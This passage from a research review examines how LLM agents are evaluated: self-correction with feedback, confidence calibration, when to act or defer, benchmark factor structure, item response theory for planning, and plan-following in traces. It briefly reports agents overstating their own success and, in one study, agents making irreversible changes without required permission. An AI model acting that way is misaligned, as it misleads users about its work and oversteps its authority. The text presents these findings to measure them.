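| Test output and diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Test output seems to help the smallest model by 12.2 points compared with the first attempt, but it does 6.1 points worse than blind retries. The differences between test output and the placebo were not statistically significant for any model.

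Verma attributes the harm to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% of blind retries. The harm was smaller for models with better first attempts, so these results don't show that strong models would also be better off without feedback.

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, found more favourable results for repair. On 164 programming problems, Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% when it could use error messages to repair its code over up to five attempts, compared with 90.9% for five independent samples, a difference of only four problems. Llama 4 Scout also did better with repair, Qwen3 32B did equally well with both, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with independent samples. But repair always used the model's most likely output, while sampling used more random ones, so the feedback wasn't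 the only difference between the two methods.

The reported reduction in token use is less convincing. With Llama 3.3 70B, repair used 112,000 tokens and sampling used 231,000, but repair stopped after a success, while sampling seems to have continued to five programs per problem, or 820 programs of about 280 tokens each. Since the model solved over 80% of the problems on its first attempt, sampling would probably have used fewer tokens than repair if it had also stopped after a success.

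Arimbur's breakdown by type of error suggests that messages help most when they point to the fault. Models eventually repaired about 77% of errors where the program used an undefined name, which the message identifies, but only about 45% of those where the program ran and gave a wrong result. However, undefined names may also be easier to fix without a message.

Independent attempts also did well on harder problems. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026), they solved more of 216 competitive programming problems than agents did for the same cost or number of model calls. These problems are self-contained, however. Independent attempts are much less useful when the agent needs a fact it can get only from the environment, such as an airline's change fee.

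### Good feedback that goes unused

A model may fail to improve because the feedback is poor or because it can't use good feedback. To separate these explanations, *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) gave models feedback based on the correct answers. When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer and, where available, a full solution, then explained the error without revealing the final answer. The model had up to ten rounds and could see all its earlier attempts and feedback.

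The solvers included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, which writes a long chain of thought before answering. At first it did better than the other solvers on several tests, but its accuracy also levelled off below the target, the accuracy of an ideal model that used all the feedback. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models remained 15 to 25 points below their targets.

The content of the feedback still made a large difference. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 problems with detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when the feedback only stated that its answer was wrong. The model had the same number of attempts in both cases, so retries can't explain the gap. However, the test has only 30 problems, so the difference amounts to eight problems, and the detailed feedback could include intermediate steps of the solution.

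o4-mini classified the errors that remained for the two Claude models. On the four tests reported, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear but the model didn't incorporate it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of these classifications. The term suggests unwillingness, but a model that understands the feedback and can't carry out the corrected step would fail in the same way. That could explain why no model exceeded 20% on multiplication with unfamiliar hexadecimal rules.

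Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between the failures and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Results improved when they sampled 25 answers and discarded any the model had already given, which suggests that repetition was part of the problem. But accuracy still fell short of the target.

These results only partly update the 2023 dispute. They show that a reasoning model could improve with outside feedback and still leave some of it unused, but not whether it could correct a final answer without such feedback. Self-correction is harder to test in reasoning models because they may already have backtracked in the chain of thought before giving a first answer.

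### Corrections that judges miss

User feedback can look useless if the evaluator doesn't notice the improvement. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) put errors into good answers, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account. Models then revised each answer once with simulated user feedback and once without.

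Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, feedback raised the rate from 42.7% to 77.9%. The models got one revision with or without feedback, so the two conditions used similar resources. However, some of the feedback explained how to fix the error, and following such an explanation takes less ability than finding the fix.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the error only with feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. With feedback from real conversations, the figure was 34%, but that result is much less certain because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic labels for which real problems had been fixed (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors).

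A developer who relied on the judge could therefore conclude that user feedback doesn't help and stop using it, even though it had fixed the errors.

### Two measures of self-evaluation

An agent that can't correct its work might still be able to detect that the work is probably wrong. Researchers usually test this by asking the agent for its probability of success, then measuring the calibration and discrimination of its answers. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is how reliably the agent gives successful runs higher confidence than failed ones.

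Suppose an agent states 80% confidence on each of ten tasks and succeeds at six. It is overconfident by 20 points, and its confidence doesn't separate good runs from bad, because it is always the same. Two other invented agents with six successes show that the measures can come apart:

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 20 points | 0.5 | 0.28 |
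| 60% on every task | 0 points | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 90% on the six successes, 70% on the four failures | 22 points | 1.0 | 0.20 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The Brier score is the average of (c − Y)<sup>2</sup>, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and they reflect both calibration and discrimination.

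The agent that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated but can't help a user decide which runs to check. The agent in the last row is the most overconfident, but a user who checked every run below 80% would find all the failures.

### Agents that predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured both properties on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A model first tried to fix the software. Separate runs of the same model then estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after seeing the proposed fix. These runs could read files but not run tests.

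| Model | Actual success | Predicted after seeing the fix | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Discrimination didn't improve when the models saw the fix. It was slightly lower for all three, though with 100 tasks the differences are well within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix raises the model's confidence.

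The benchmark probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because some of its broken tasks reject correct work. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks are broken. Even if Gemini solved every one of those and had its work wrongly rejected, its actual success rate would be at most 52%, well below the 77% it predicted.

Averaging the estimates an agent makes during a run can be misleading. Claude's mean estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. The last two are only about 10 points from its true success rate of 27%, but its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52 because its confidence dropped in successful runs as well as failed ones.

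Asking the model to look for bugs before estimating made it less overconfident. In one case, the model gave a fix an 85% chance of success after an ordinary review. When asked to look for bugs, it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave the fix only a 25% chance. The fix failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, this prompt lowered confidence by about as much on successes as on failures, so it improved calibration but not discrimination. Adjusting all the original estimates with a formula would have improved calibration more.

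Earlier models had similar problems. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, but most could predict their successes better than chance. Reasoning models did no better than others on multi-step tasks.

Training can improve an agent's confidence, but the apparent gains may have several causes. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The reward for a stated confidence c was

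1 − (c − Y)<sup>2</sup>,

which is highest on average when c equals the true probability of success. On the mock shopping site WebShop, AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85.

A high AUROC can mean that the agent recognises an easy task, that it is near the end of a run, or that it can tell the attempt is going well. Hathidara tested the second explanation with a predictor that used only the step number and output length. Its AUROC was 0.80 on WebShop and 0.79 in ALFWorld, where the trained agent's was only 0.68. After Hathidara corrected for both factors, the trained agent's confidence still predicted success better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.81 on WebShop and 0.63 in ALFWorld.

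Hathidara then trained the agent while it played ALFWorld, with several attempts at each game. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which games it was likely to fail, but it had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same game. Such an agent could help a user choose which tasks to delegate, but would be less useful for deciding whether to stop a particular run.

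### When to act and when to step back

Even with a perfect estimate of its chance of success, an agent needs to weigh the value of success against the harm of failure to decide whether to act. If a success is worth B and a failure does harm L, acting is better than doing nothing when the probability of success is above L / (B + L). An agent with an 80% chance of success should act if B and L are equal, but not if L is nine times B, because the threshold is then 90%.

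*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao et al., 2026) studied such choices in ToolSandbox, the simulated environment with contacts and messages. At each decision point, the agent had up to four options: ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. An ordinary trace shows only what happened after the option the agent chose, so the researchers copied the environment at 1,036 decision points, forced the agent to take each available option for one turn, and then let it continue normally. This gave them 3,115 outcomes.

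They scored each outcome as

y = s − λc − ηr,

where s is task success, c is the cost of the interaction, and r is 1 if the agent made an irreversible change without the required permission. The weights λ and η set the penalties. As an invented example with both weights at 1, suppose that booking a flight immediately has an 80% chance of success, a cost of 0.1 and a 30% chance of being unauthorised. Its expected score is 0.4. Asking the user first, with a 90% chance of success, a cost of 0.3 and no risk, scores 0.6.

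A small controller model trained on these outcomes then chose the type of action for a larger agent. When the controller stayed in charge for the whole run, it overrode the agent at about 93% of decision points, and the overall score fell by 0.071. Liu and colleagues then added a rule that returned control to the agent once the controller had proposed the same type of action three times in a row. With this rule, the controller intervened at about 23% of decision points, and the score rose by 0.034. "Stepping back" here means that the controller hands control to the agent, not to a person.

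The average gains on new kinds of task were between 0.022 and 0.058 for three sizes of agent, but for two of the sizes the margin of error included zero. Serious errors also became more frequent in every evaluation that reported them, so the higher scores don't mean the agent was safer. It's unclear how much the controller had learned, because the experiments couldn't distinguish its benefit from that of a fixed schedule with about as many interventions. The training data were also unstable, with the best option changing at 345 of 725 decision points when the researchers repeated the labelling three times.

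### Critique, confidence and stopping

Self-critique, confidence and knowing when to stop each need their own test, though people often call all of them "self-evaluation" or "self-awareness". When an agent critiques its own work, it should find real faults without inventing others. Its confidence should match its success rate and be higher on runs that succeed than on runs that fail. Its decision to stop should save more than it loses, which depends partly on the resources that continuing would use and the harm a mistake would do.

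An agent can do well on one measure of self-evaluation and badly on another. Prompting GPT-5.2-Codex to find bugs made its confidence more realistic but did not help it identify failed fixes. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, a rule that chose actions based on the agent's stated confidence did slightly worse than always choosing the single best type of action. Barkan found that models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, but the estimates were too optimistic. Training such a model to be generally more cautious could make it give up on tasks it can do, while improving its estimates would address the cause.

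*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) reports separate accuracies for knowing and acting, which can differ greatly. A combined "self-awareness" score would hide this difference. On one set of single-step tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking scored 94.2% for knowing and 3.6% for acting. On a set of multi-step tasks, GPT-4o scored 4.6% for knowing and 64.6% for acting.

Tests of when agents stop, like tests of impossible goals, have to count the solvable tasks that an agent gives up on. *BAGEN* (2026) asks agents either to estimate how much of their budget they still need or to answer that the task is impossible. It reports both the tokens saved by stopping and the rate of false aborts. Deciding when to stop involves more than recognising an impossible goal, because an agent may also need to abandon a possible task that uses too many resources.

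### Late and ambiguous feedback

In most of these experiments, feedback arrives soon after the attempt and clearly refers to it, but real feedback can arrive weeks later. If a user complains about the $110 charge after seeing a bank statement, the agent has to connect the complaint with the right booking and then with the step where it ignored the fee. Reflexion's agents also had to work out which action caused a failure, but they did so right after a short game and could then start over.

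An airline booking can't be reset, which also makes the equal-cost test harder to apply, because retrying without feedback could mean paying for a second change. Researchers could run the comparison in a simulated booking system. They could delay the same complaint by different numbers of tasks and check whether the agent's next bookings improve more than those of an agent that never receives the complaint.

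The experiments also leave out much of the ambiguity. Jiang and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which excluded about half of what they found in real conversations. In one excluded example, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. The first recipe wasn't wrong, so a test that only counts repaired errors can't measure how well an agent handles such a request. A user who writes "this isn't what I wanted" about the flight could mean the price, departure time or airline, and a good agent might need to ask before changing anything.

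## Whether test scores show one ability or several

Like "self-evaluation", the words "reasoning" and "planning" might each cover several abilities. Researchers can test this by comparing the scores of many models on many tests. If two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should also do well on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on these two tests should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities, which they call discriminant validity.

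*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If their scores correlate, that is some evidence that both measure mathematical ability. But if MATH scores correlated just as strongly with scores on a geography quiz, the correlations would only be evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

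### Benchmarks that rise and fall together

Results for language models are fairly close to the geography case. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, which are 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so sharing a category makes a modest difference.

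*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. A single factor, or one number per model that helps predict all its scores, accounted for 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations of this kind, not simply to the number of things someone can do.

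Test scores may also reflect a second factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component and a smaller one of borderline significance. Models that score high on the smaller one seem good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics.

Scores on tests meant to measure the same ability can correlate weakly. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a card-sorting test in which they had to notice that a hidden rule had changed. The scores correlated at only 0.24 with scores on another test that should also require cognitive flexibility. However, with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8.

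*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends starting with a theory of how abilities relate. Reasoning scores, for instance, should correlate with working memory but not with social intelligence. Language models would probably fail the second check on any test, because nearly all their scores correlate with each other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which applies both kinds of check to 56 benchmarks, acknowledges that it doesn't account for this general ability. Its analysis also uses underspecified concepts, a problem the review of 445 benchmarks found in many definitions.

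### Whether size explains the agreement

Larger models tend to score higher on all kinds of tasks, which could explain why scores on different tasks correlate. Kearns studied 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult questions. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after an adjustment for parameter count. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but among models of similar size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on many others.

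An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns then added model size to the analysis and replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. This produced three sizeable factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Tasks that people might all call "reasoning" were on different factors. Logical deduction was mostly on the second, along with detecting sarcasm, while keeping track of shuffled objects was on the third.

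Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. But a version with the curve but without size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The number of abilities the analysis finds therefore depends partly on the assumed shape of the relation between ability and score.

The sample of 4,395 models is also less informative than its size suggests, because many models on such leaderboards are close variants of one another. In an earlier study of the same leaderboard, Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591, partly by removing redundant ones.

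Kearns also tested the factors by using them to predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. Their predictions were more accurate than a rival method's on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, works with single questions, or items, instead of total scores. In its simplest form, each test-taker has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer is

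p = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the observed successes and failures. Only the differences between ability and difficulty affect the chance of success, so researchers choose a zero point, such as the average ability.

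*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive computer security, applies this method to agents. Three tiers of agents have predicted chances of success of 77%, 61% and 42% on the task of median difficulty. The strongest tier's ability is therefore about 1.2 units above that task's difficulty, and the weakest tier's is about 0.3 below it. The best single agent has a predicted chance below 50% on 66 of the 250 tasks. Every agent tried every task equally often, so the method ranks agents in the same order as their ordinary success rates. Its advantage here is that it puts agents and tasks on the same scale.

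The terms "ability" and "difficulty" can be misleading. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that an agent's estimated ability may partly reflect its harness and tools, and that a task's estimated difficulty may partly reflect overly strict scoring. For example, a task that rejects correct work would look very hard.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats an agent's ability as the sum of a model ability and a harness ability. This makes it possible to compare agents across benchmarks, but it implies that the better of two models is better in every harness. The sum therefore can't represent results like those of Li and colleagues' command-line tests, where the better model changed with the harness.

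### Two planning abilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory to test whether planning is one ability. The 1,040 test items came from ACPBench-Hard, which asks eight kinds of question about formal planning tasks, with 130 items of each kind. Models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families answered directly, with a chain of thought, or in an agent harness where they could keep notes in files. Each combination of model and condition counted as a separate test-taker.

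With two abilities, there are at least two ways to calculate the chance of success. If an item requires both, the chances multiply:

p = σ(θ<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>1</sub>) × σ(θ<sub>2</sub> − b<sub>2</sub>).

If strength in one ability can offset weakness in the other, the abilities add up before the conversion to a probability, and the item has a single difficulty d:

p = σ(θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub> − d).

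Suppose a model's chance is 0.9 on the first ability and 0.2 on the second. If it must succeed on both, its probability of success is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. For the other formula, let d be the sum of the two difficulties. A chance of 0.9 means ability exceeds difficulty by 2.20, and a chance of 0.2 means it falls short by 1.39. These add to 0.81, which gives a probability of about 0.69. If the stronger chance then rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the first result rises only from 0.18 to 0.20, but the second rises from 0.69 to 0.96.

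The formula that requires both abilities fitted the answers better than one with a single ability. Huang and colleagues call the two abilities operational reasoning, which covers judging single actions and their immediate effects, and structural enumeration, which covers judging what can be reached at all. In the Paris-to-London delivery, working out what changes when the truck drives mostly requires operational reasoning. Recognising that the package can never reach London without a road mostly requires structural enumeration, as does finding a landmark, a fact that must become true in every valid plan.

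These are the results for six of the eight kinds of question:

| What the model has to do | Difficulty on the second ability | Correct when it writes the answer | Correct when it answers yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the first faulty step in a plan | −1.64 | 46% | 71% |
| Say what an action changes | −0.85 | 46% | 85% |
| Decide which facts can ever become true | 0.50 | 29% | 75% |
| Find a landmark | 0.64 | 25% | 77% |
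| List every action possible now | 1.06 | 16% | 82% |
| Find an action that can never become possible | 3.63 | 3% | 63% |

The results in the last column are less impressive than they look, because guessing yes or no would score about 50% if both answers were equally common.

Larger models had much more of the first ability but hardly more of the second. In a regression, each unit of logarithmic model size added 4.34 to the first and 0.07 to the second. A chain of thought was associated with a gain of 1.81 in the first and a loss of 0.39 in the second. The agent harness raised overall accuracy above that of a chain of thought for only one of the eight models where it worked properly.

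### How firm the number two is

Adding abilities to a formula always gives it more freedom to fit the data, so researchers penalise complexity or test the formula on answers they held out. These are the results when every ability is required, with lower numbers better:

| Number of abilities | Held-out error | AIC | BIC as published | BIC for 27 test-takers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.357 | 21,245 | 21,460 | 22,656 |
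| Two | 0.325 | 20,978 | 21,408 | 23,801 |
| Three | 0.321 | 22,824 | 23,468 | 27,057 |
| Four | 0.319 | 24,773 | 25,632 | 30,418 |

AIC and BIC add a penalty for each estimated parameter to the error on the data used for fitting. The penalty is 2 for AIC and ln n for BIC, where n is the number of observations. The published BIC values correspond to n = 9, the number of AI models in this analysis. But each model answered in three conditions, which makes 27 test-takers. The last column recalculates BIC with n = 27. The one-ability account then has the best BIC, as it does for any n of 10 or more.

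AIC is best with two abilities, the recalculated BIC with one, and held-out error with four. Held-out error is probably the best guide, because AIC and BIC count every parameter in full even though the fitting method restricts how far the parameters can vary. Most of the reduction in held-out error comes from adding the second ability. The practical gain is small, though, since the formula's accuracy on held-out answers rises from 84.7% to 86.1%. The held-out answers also came from models and items that appeared in the fitting data, so this test doesn't show that the same two abilities would describe new models.

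The evidence that models need both abilities is weaker than it appears. Huang and colleagues found that the formula with offsetting abilities did little better than one with a single ability, and concluded that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. But their formula adds the two abilities with the same weights for every item. This gives a single number for each model, so the formula can't describe anything that a single ability couldn't. A fairer comparison would let some items depend more on the first ability and others more on the second.

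The models had at most 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones might behave differently. Even within this range, larger models answered more of the second group of questions correctly. With a chain of thought, the average score for deciding which facts can become true was 28.5%, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9%. The formula attributes most such gains to the first ability, which these questions also require to some extent. Scores on the hardest questions were near zero, which makes any improvement hard to detect.

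### Supplying the missing ability

Huang and colleagues also tested their interpretation. They computed which facts were reachable and added the complete list to the prompt, without stating the answer. Qwen3.5-27B's score for deciding which facts can become true rose to 70.0%. A false list lowered the score by 22.8 points compared with no list, and irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the content of the list mattered. When the model wrote its own program to compute the list, it scored 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly.

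The complete list raised the estimate of the second ability and left the estimate of the first about the same, as the interpretation predicts. But most of the benefit came from one kind of question. The score on questions about landmarks fell from 53.8% to 52.3%, and the score on questions about actions that can never become possible rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that only the source of the enumeration affects the second ability, but another of their results contradicts this. A loop similar to Reflexion, in which the model analysed its failures, also raised the second ability by about as much as the list did, bringing the landmark score to 65.4%. General methods may therefore improve the second ability more than the comparison of model sizes suggests.

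Huang and colleagues also compared the models' answers with their hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from these numbers whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgments. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model was wrong. Huang and colleagues call this "externalization failure", meaning that the information was present in the model's hidden states but missing from its answer.

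The numbers don't fully support that description. If the models had judged at random, independently of the probe, the probe would have been right and the model wrong in 0.66 × 0.50 = 33% of cases. The probe also learned from correct answers, so it may have found a pattern that the model never uses. The complete list of reachable facts fixed a similar share of errors whether the probe had been right (12.2%) or wrong (14.3%).

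### Swapping an agent's modules

Some agents have separate modules for planning, reasoning and other jobs, each with its own prompt, so researchers can measure each module's contribution by replacing it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, did this with CapaBench, a set of over 1,500 tasks. Their agent has four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. At first, a small model, Llama3-8B, runs all four. They then put a second model in every combination of modules, which gives 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 versions of the agent.

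They divided the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. Suppose an agent with two modules succeeds on 20% of tasks. A better planning module alone raises this to 30%, a better action module alone raises it to 50%, and both together raise it to 80%. The better planning module adds 10 percentage points if it is added first and 30 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 20. The better action module adds 30 points if first and 50 if second, so its value is 40. The two values add up to the total gain of 60 points.

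For a set N of modules, the general formula is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where v(S) is the success rate when the modules in S use the new model. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the modules in S come before module i.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all four modules, accuracy rose from 18.0% to 83.4% in mathematics and from 1.0% to 60.8% on operating-system tasks. The credit, in percentage points, went to very different modules:

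| Module | Mathematics | Operating-system tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Reasoning | 13.1 | 45.8 |
| Action | 44.2 | 7.1 |
| Reflection | 4.2 | −0.8 |

In mathematics, the action module probably did much of what people would call reasoning, since it had to carry out the solution, so these values don't mean that mathematics needs little reasoning. On operating-system tasks, the reasoning module may have worked out most of the command before the action module wrote it. The values show which of this agent's modules benefited from a better model, and the agent's designers chose the modules' names.

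Reflection contributed little to performance with most models and tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model often can't find the cause of its own errors without outside information, which fits the experiments on self-correction.

The Shapley value also doesn't show how modules interact. In the two-module example, the separate gains of 10 and 30 points add up to 40, but the modules gain 60 together. The Shapley value splits the extra 20 equally, even though neither module produces it alone. A module's Shapley value can also be negative. When Llama3-70B replaced a smaller Llama model on ticket-ordering tasks, the success rate fell from 19.9% to 1.6%, and the action module's value was −27.5 points. A larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at choosing flights, so it may have worked badly with this harness or its output format.

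The choice of default model also matters. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on robot tasks with GPT-3.5 as the default, 92% of pairs of models kept the same order for reasoning, but only 58% did for reflection, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

To check that the Shapley values measure abilities, Yang and colleagues had another model grade individual planning, reasoning and action steps in algebra. The grades correlated with the matching Shapley values at 0.81, 0.77 and 0.67. But stronger models tend to do better on everything, so these correlations show only convergent validity. Discriminant validity would also require the Shapley value for planning to correlate more with planning grades than with action grades, and they don't report that comparison.

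### Why a factor is not yet a mechanism

A factor summarises differences between models, and different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of differences. If scores for planning and arithmetic rise together, one mechanism inside the models may contribute to both, or developers who spend more on training may improve two separate mechanisms at once. Similarly, richer countries tend to have both better roads and better schools, although roads and schools are different things.

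Factor analysis can also miss a mechanism that exists. If every model tested were equally good at copying names from the prompt, that skill would cause no differences in scores and so wouldn't show up as a factor, even if every task depended on it.

The design of a test can also create factors. Huang and colleagues use a formula that gives each of the eight kinds of question its own baseline difficulty, and they acknowledge that the benchmark's division into these kinds may have contributed to their finding of two abilities.

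Replacing a module gives stronger evidence about causes than correlations do, but each module in CapaBench is a whole language model with a prompt. To show that the second planning ability is a mechanism, researchers would need to find the part of a model responsible for it and disable that part. The model should then get worse at judging what can be reached while still judging single actions well.

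Huang and colleagues looked for neurons in Qwen3.5-27B whose activity tracked an item's difficulty on each of two abilities. Their selection rule assigned each neuron to at most one ability, so the 50 neurons most closely linked to one ability could not overlap with the 50 linked to the other. Each group of 50 predicted difficulty less accurately than the whole layer did.

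## Plans and alternative paths in the record of an agent's steps

Replacing a module shows how much it adds to an agent's score, but not what the agent did to get that score. To find out, researchers label the record of a run, called a trace. They mark, for instance, which actions carried out a step of the plan and which were attempts at another route.

### Plans that agents write but don't carry out

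In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents choose one of four kinds of plan and write it out before acting. A fixed plan sets every step in advance, while a sequential plan lets the agent revise the remaining steps as it goes. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals, and a search plan lists several candidate plans. The harness then put the plan in the prompt of an ordinary ReAct agent, which could ignore it.

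A rule-based program compared each plan with the actions that followed. It ignored any text that didn't call for an action and passed the run only if it could match every remaining step to an action, in the plan's order. Extra actions in between didn't count against the agent. In one household task, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent visited two countertops before it took a mug, then did the rest in order, so the run passed.

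Most runs failed this test. Across three models and four benchmarks, the share that passed ranged from 12.1% (Gemma-4 on SWE-bench Verified) to 67.9% (DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena, a set of website tasks). It fell steeply as plans got longer. These are the results for Qwen3.6, where the first column also includes plans of fewer than four steps:

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
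|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 23.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 36.1% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.5% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| WebArena (websites) | 42.2% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 5.4% |

Some of this decline is expected, because mistakes add up over a long plan as they do over a long chain of tool calls. On Mind2Web, the rate for plans of four or five steps implies that the agent carries out each step about 77% of the time. That predicts 19% for six or seven steps and 10% for eight to ten, close to the actual rates. In ALFWorld, the same calculation predicts 23% and 13%, well above the actual 9.5% and 1.2%, so longer plans there must have had some further problem, which may have been the kind of plan. Qwen carried out 4.6% of its hierarchical plans in ALFWorld, which averaged 9.1 steps, and 30.5% of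 its sequential plans, which averaged 5.0.

The exact rates deserve little trust. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71% of them, a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. Oota and colleagues point out that the program agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. But with agreement this low, we have no reliable way to tell which of these runs followed their plans. The program may even have contributed to the decline, because a longer plan gives it more chances to miss a step that the agent carried out.

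### Plans that the harness supplies

Labelling is easier when every run has the same plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software. Its instructions tell the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. A program assigned each action to one of these phases. For example, it counted a new test as reproduction if the agent wrote it before the first code edit and as validation if afterwards. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions without seeing the program's labels, and all three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss's kappa was 0.99). Recognising a code edit is presumably much easier than deciding whether a whole run follows a freely worded plan.

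They scored each run in three ways:

- **Coverage** is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run.
- **Order** is the largest number of phases that first appear in the right order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- **Fidelity** is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent adds phases of its own.

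The overall score is the geometric mean of the three. In one run, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before it had looked at the code. The four phases first appeared at positions 5, 1, 8 and 10. Three of these (1, 8 and 10) are in increasing order, so the order score is 0.75 and the overall score is 0.91. Another agent went straight from finding the code to patching it. Skipping two phases halved both its coverage and order scores, so its overall score was 0.63.

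Agents followed the plan more closely on issues they solved. This doesn't show that compliance helps, because a simple bug makes it easier both to follow the plan and to find a fix. Liu and colleagues got better evidence by changing the plan. Success rates fell when they removed it and rose when the harness repeated it every five steps. A bad plan lowered success rates more than having no plan. Success rates also fell when they deleted a phase that the agent usually skipped. The written plan can therefore affect a run in ways that labelling the run's phases doesn't reveal.

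### When leaving a plan is sensible

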